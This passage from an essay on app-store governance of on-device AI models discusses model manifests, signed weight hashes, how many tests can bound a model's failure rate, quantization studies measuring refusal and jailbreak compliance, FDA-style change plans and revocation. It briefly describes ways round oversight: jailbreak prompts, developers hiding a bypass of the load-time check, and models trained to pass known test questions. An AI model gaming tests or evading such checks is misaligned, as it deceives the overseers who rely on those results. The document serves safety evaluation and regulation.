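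Apple already requires a simpler list, the privacy manifest, in which developers state what data an app or software library uses and why. Apple's *Privacy updates for App Store submissions* told developers that from May 2024 they couldn't upload an app that used certain system functions without giving an approved reason. Apple's *Third-party SDK requirements* names popular libraries that need their own manifest and, in some cases, a signature. The check is automatic. In *App Store Review Invalid Binary*, a thread on Apple's support forum, a developer describes submitting an app and getting an email within ten minutes that named the library with the missing manifest.

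| | SPDX's AI profile | CycloneDX | Apple's privacy manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | AI systems and models | Software parts, including models | Data use by apps and libraries |
| Most useful part for a store | Limitations, test measures, safety risks | Version and parent model | Approved reasons for using certain functions |
| Does Apple check it at upload? | No | No | Yes |

A store could combine the two approaches by taking a few fields from SPDX and CycloneDX and checking them at upload, as Apple does with privacy manifests. The diary app's list might look like this:

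| Field | Mood classifier | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Trained by the developer | A public model, retrained by the developer |
| Version | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Purpose | Labels the mood of a diary entry | Talks with the user about their day |
| Delivery route | Inside the app | Developer's server |

The store's software could search each uploaded app for model files and reject the app if it found one that wasn't on the list. It would have more trouble with a model that the app downloads later. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that had machine-learning libraries but no model file, and a store could ask the developers of such apps to explain. Some would lie, but a false entry on a form is easier to prove than a breach of a vague rule on hidden features.

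Even a short form can be a burden. In *AppStoreConnect requirements for SDK signature and privacy manifest*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a company complains that nobody has answered its questions about the manifests and says that without a reply it will be "unable to develop and provide services". This is only one complaint, but it suggests a store should answer questions about a new form before it starts rejecting apps. Four fields per model would take most developers a few minutes. A full safety assessment could take a small company weeks, so it makes sense to ask for one only when the model's purpose is risky.

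### Tying the app to approved weights

The list records which model the developer says the app uses. A hash can show whether the phone has that exact file. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns any file into a 64-character code. The code for the word "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, but capitalizing the "h" changes the start to 185f8db3. Changing a single weight in a model changes its code just as much. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

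The phone also needs to check that the list of approved codes is genuine, which it can do with a digital signature. The store signs the list with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to do this for models, in which a single signature covers a list containing a hash for every file.

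For the diary's chat model, the process could work like this:

1. The developer gives the store the model's files.
2. The store tests them, calculates their hashes and signs the list.
3. The phone downloads the files from the developer's server, along with the signed list.
4. The phone checks the signature, calculates the hashes again and loads the model only if they all match.

Suppose the developer then puts warmer weights on the server without telling the store. The phone would find this (the codes are invented and shortened):

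| File | Hash in the signed list | Hash on the phone | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e… | b04a… | No |
| Vocabulary | 51d9… | 51d9… | Yes |
| Settings | e8a2… | e8a2… | Yes |

The phone would not load the new model. The store could therefore control which model the app uses without hosting a 2.5 GB file, and the developer could keep using a private server.

The check works only if something on the phone enforces it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends checking a model just before the software loads it. The operating system could do this for models that use its own AI functions. But many apps bring their own software for running models, and those models' weights look like any other data to the operating system. For those apps, the store would have to require the check in the app's code and look for it during review, and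 a dishonest developer might hide a way around it.

Signing models is already common in some places. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its online catalogue, according to CoSAI. Fewer systems check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers download models, reports that people still have to check them manually at download.

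### What a signature doesn't prove

A valid signature shows that the key's owner approved these exact files, but CoSAI notes that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. If the store's tests missed that the diary's chat model encourages self-harm, the phone would still load the model.

A signature on the original model may also be no use for checking the copy on the phone. Developers usually shrink a language model before they put it on a phone, often by rounding each weight to one of 16 values. This method, called 4-bit quantization, cuts the file to about a quarter of its original size. The new file has a different hash, so the original maker's signature no longer matches.

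Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a popular format for these smaller files. Two had no model file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything an outsider would need to recreate the same file from the original. When the researchers worked out the missing details for four collections, they could reproduce seven of eight files exactly. The copies were probably genuine, but nobody could have confirmed that from the published information.

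A signature from whoever shrank the model proves who made the smaller copy, but not that the copy is faithful to the original. A store can avoid much of this problem by testing and signing the exact file that phones will run. It then doesn't need to rely on where the copy came from or assume that the original maker's safety tests still apply.

This matters for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. A store that accepted only files it could recreate from a signed original would have rejected all 198 of those collections. A store that allowed only approved hashes would also rule out apps that let people load any model they like. Writing about the AI Act, Meyers and colleagues objected to treating a simple repository like a commercial platform, and their objection applies here too. But *Position*, a paper on the supply chain of open models, argues that these models carry serious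 risks, including attackers replacing a model with malware, and that attackers have already exploited some of these risks.

One compromise is to check any model that an app downloads by default but treat a model the user picks as the user's own file, with a clear warning. A web browser works in a similar way, since the store reviews the browser but not every website. The store would have to watch for developers who avoid the check by giving users only one model to pick.

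### Who should hold the key?

If Apple and Google were the only ones who could sign models, each could block any model in its store, including those that compete with its own. Phillip Shoemaker's complaint about unexplained penalties would then apply to models as well. EU competition law limits how the stores can use this power, but a developer would still have to notice unfair treatment and prove it.

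The signing standards allow someone other than the store to judge a model. CoSAI describes signed claims of the form "model X has property P", which anyone can add. An independent laboratory could test the diary's model and sign the result, and the store could accept results from any laboratory that met its published conditions. The same laboratories could test Apple's and Google's system models, which would help address store owners checking their own work. But tests cost money, and a developer who pays for one may look for the most lenient laboratory.

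A public log would help too. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a free signing service that records each signature in a log, so that a company can notice if an insider signs a model in its name. If a store publicly logged each submission and approval, outsiders could see whether it took longer to approve rivals' models than its own.

### How many tests are enough?

Even a good laboratory can't try every possible conversation, so it has to estimate how often a model fails from a sample. Suppose the model gives a dangerous reply with probability p. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is

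(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. With one failure in 3,000, the bound would be about 0.16%.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100,000 replies at that rate |
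|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A reviewer who chats with the diary for ten minutes might see 30 replies. Even if all 30 are fine, the model could still fail on one reply in ten.

Apple handled about 9.1 million submissions in 2025, so testing each one 3,000 times would produce about 27 billion replies. Most submissions don't need this. If 1% contained a new generative model (a guess, since nobody seems to have counted them), the store would have to test about 91,000 models and generate 273 million replies a year. At two seconds per reply, the slower speed for hints in the word game Palabrita, about 17 phones running day and night could generate them all. Long conversations would need more phones, but Apple or Google could afford the computing.

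Reading the replies is much harder. At ten seconds each, it would take a person about 758,000 hours, which is a year of full-time work for more than 400 people. The store would have to use another AI model to judge most of the replies, and that model would make mistakes too.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared an automatic judge's labels with his own. The judge labelled 21% of one model's replies harmful, while Kaya labelled 38% harmful. Much of the disagreement concerned replies that the test cut off after 128 tokens, so a judge might do better with complete ones. But if a judge caught only half of all failures, passing 3,000 tests would support a failure rate below 0.2%, not 0.1%.

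### When tests aren't independent

The formula assumes that each test is an independent random sample of the conversations people will have. Store tests could violate that assumption in several ways.

Many test questions may be versions of the same one. If a laboratory writes 100 wordings for each of 30 topics, and the model responds the same way to every wording of a topic, the laboratory has in effect run 30 tests, even if it reports 3,000. The bound is then about 10%. Repeating a question exactly can be even less useful. When Kaya reran 100 prompts with the same weights and no random choice of words, two models gave identical replies every time.

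The tests may also miss how people use the app. Someone using a diary app might talk to the model every night for a month, and the model might become dangerous only after it has read weeks of despairing entries. Thousands of one-question tests would not reveal that. Someone who wants a harmful answer will also keep trying questions until one works, rather than ask them at random. And if the developer knows the test questions in advance, it can train the model to pass.

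Mistakes also add up across a store. If 91,000 models each had a true failure rate of 0.1%, about 5% of them, or 4,500, would pass all 3,000 tests by luck.

A label saying "tested and safe" would therefore mislead people. The store could publish what the laboratory tested, how many independent topics it covered and how many failures it found. Most users wouldn't read this, but researchers and journalists could check whether the tests suited the app. For an app aimed at people in distress, the store should also require long test conversations, even if it can afford only a few hundred of them.

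Small developers would struggle to pay for thousands of tests, but many of them use the same public models. If the store recognised the hash of a model it had already tested, it could reuse the results and test only the app's own instructions and filters. However, this would push developers towards popular models from large companies, because a small firm's unusual model would need the full set of tests.

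### How small changes alter a model

A store also has to decide when old results stop being valid. Several studies suggest that it shouldn't ignore even small technical changes, such as a new way of compressing the file.

Kaya tested three chat models small enough to run on a phone, comparing each original with a 4-bit copy. In one test, he wrote the first few words of a harmful reply and let the model continue. In the other, he gave the model jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make it ignore its safety training, and let it start its own reply. According to an automatic judge, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued the harmful reply in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. The copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreaks, compared with 45.0% for the original. Neither model changed significantly in the other test, and Qwen3-4B didn't change significantly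 in either. The Llama copy also seemed to refuse more harmless requests written in the same style as the jailbreaks, so it hadn't simply become safer.

Kaya tested whether any change of the same size would have done this by altering the weights at random. The effects averaged close to zero, so the particular pattern of rounding mattered. When he applied only half of Llama's rounding error, a standard measure of quality barely changed, but the model already complied 5.8 percentage points less often. The 8-bit copies showed no clear shift. They are also nearly twice as large as the 4-bit copies, so if the diary's 2.5 GB chat model is a 4-bit file, an 8-bit version would exceed Google Play's 4 GB limit.

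*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and compression method and found larger changes. In ten of them, the model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points, while the quality of its ordinary answers held roughly steady or improved. A developer who checked only that the diary still wrote good replies could miss the drop in refusals.

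The two studies got different results for Llama-3.2-3B compressed with a method called AWQ. Kadadekar's copy refused 23 points less often, while Kaya's showed no significant change on jailbreaks. The studies used different prompts and separately made copies, so both results could be right. Either way, a store can't approve "Llama with AWQ" as a category and has to test each file.

Changes in a model's answers can also cancel out in its average score. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study in which compression switched 5 to 14% of answers between right and wrong, although overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites findings that retraining a model on just 100 harmless examples can severely weaken its safety behaviour. That amount of training would fall far below the EU's threshold for when a developer becomes a model's provider,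 which is a third of the original training compute.

The amount of change is therefore a poor trigger for review. A new hash is a better first trigger, because any change to the file produces one. The store could then ask the old and new models a standard set of safety questions and compare the answers. Kadadekar also tried a less demanding screen, based on changes in the wording of a model's refusals. It flagged all ten dangerous copies and cleared about two-thirds of the others, but he had designed it with the same data, so a store would need to test it on new models before relying on it.

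### Agreeing on changes in advance

If every new hash led to a full review, developers might stop fixing their models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem in medical devices that use AI. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can submit a plan for future changes when it first applies for approval. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

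The plan has three parts: what the company will change, how it will make and test each change, and what the benefits and risks are. An FDA webinar gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The company's plan allows it to make the software faster as long as accuracy stays above a set level. The company retrains the model, which becomes 20% faster and just as accurate, so it doesn't need a new application. Later, the company wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, which the plan doesn't mention, so it has to apply again.

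Companies have used such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, on patients whose data the company hadn't used for training.

A store could borrow the idea for the diary:

| Change | What the store would do |
|---|---|
| Retrain the mood classifier with the same labels | Accept it if it passes the agreed tests |
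| Compress the chat model in a new way | Compare the old and new files automatically |
| Make the chat model warmer | Review it, unless the plan includes tests for dependence |
| Let the chat model advise on medication | Require a new application |
| Keep the model but remove its filter | Test the whole app again |

The last row needs a separate trigger, because the model's hash stays the same. The store would have to include the filter and the model's instructions in the signed list.

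The warmer model is the hardest to plan for. The FDA wants planned changes to be specific enough to test, and "friendlier" is too vague. The developer could promise that the new model will still suggest outside help when a user mentions self-harm, and that it won't urge people to stay when they say goodnight. A laboratory could test both promises, but it would be much harder to test whether lonely people come to depend on the app over several months.

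The EU AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems. As *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains, a provider needs a new assessment after a substantial change unless it defined the change in advance. The Act doesn't say how detailed the definition has to be. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that plans made in advance cover only changes a company can foresee, and makers of new kinds of AI often can't.

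The FDA hasn't decided how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, it asked the public how it should assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). In its reply, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the FDA's aim but warns that a badly designed system could delay useful products and discourage investment. App developers could make the same argument more strongly, since most apps carry less risk than a medical device and earn less money. That is a good reason to let a torch app or a puzzle game skip most of these steps, but it only weakly supports exempting a chatbot that talks to people about suicide.

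### Stopping a model on an offline phone

Once a store has a list of hashes, it can also publish a signed list of the ones it has withdrawn. Phones would download the list regularly and refuse to load any model on it. The store could block one model without removing the whole app, so people using a diary app, for example, could still read their entries.

The list can't reach an offline phone, so approvals could also expire. Suppose the diary's approval lasts 30 days and the phone renews it whenever it has a connection. If the store withdraws the model, a phone that stays offline will stop using it within 30 days. A shorter limit would protect people sooner but would be more likely to cut off someone who is offline on a long trip. The limit could depend on the risk, with perhaps a week for a model that discusses mental health and no expiry for one that blurs backgrounds.

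Expiry dates would do little to stop someone who wants the harmful model. The user of a nudify app could set back the phone's clock or copy the weights to a computer that doesn't check the date. Expiry dates would also let the store disable models remotely, so a mistake could disable a model in thousands of apps at once. The store should therefore have to give a reason for disabling a model, and let the phone return to the last approved model if that one is still safe.

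Declarations would make withdrawals more complete. If researchers found a dangerous fault in a public model, the store could search for every app that declared that model's hash. It would also need to search the parent-model field, because a retrained or compressed copy has a different hash but may have the same fault.

The store needs user reports to find such faults. The diary's report button could add the model's hash and the app's version to the messages the user chooses to share. The report should go to the store as well as the developer, because a developer may ignore complaints or not realise that other apps have the same problem. On Steam, reports of illegal content go to both.

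Suppose a chat model gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 times. A run of 3,000 tests would probably miss it. An app whose users get a million replies a month would produce about 100 dangerous ones. If users reported one in 50, the developer would get two complaints and might dismiss them as flukes. But if 20 apps of that size used the same model file, the store would get about 40 complaints a month linked to the same hash.
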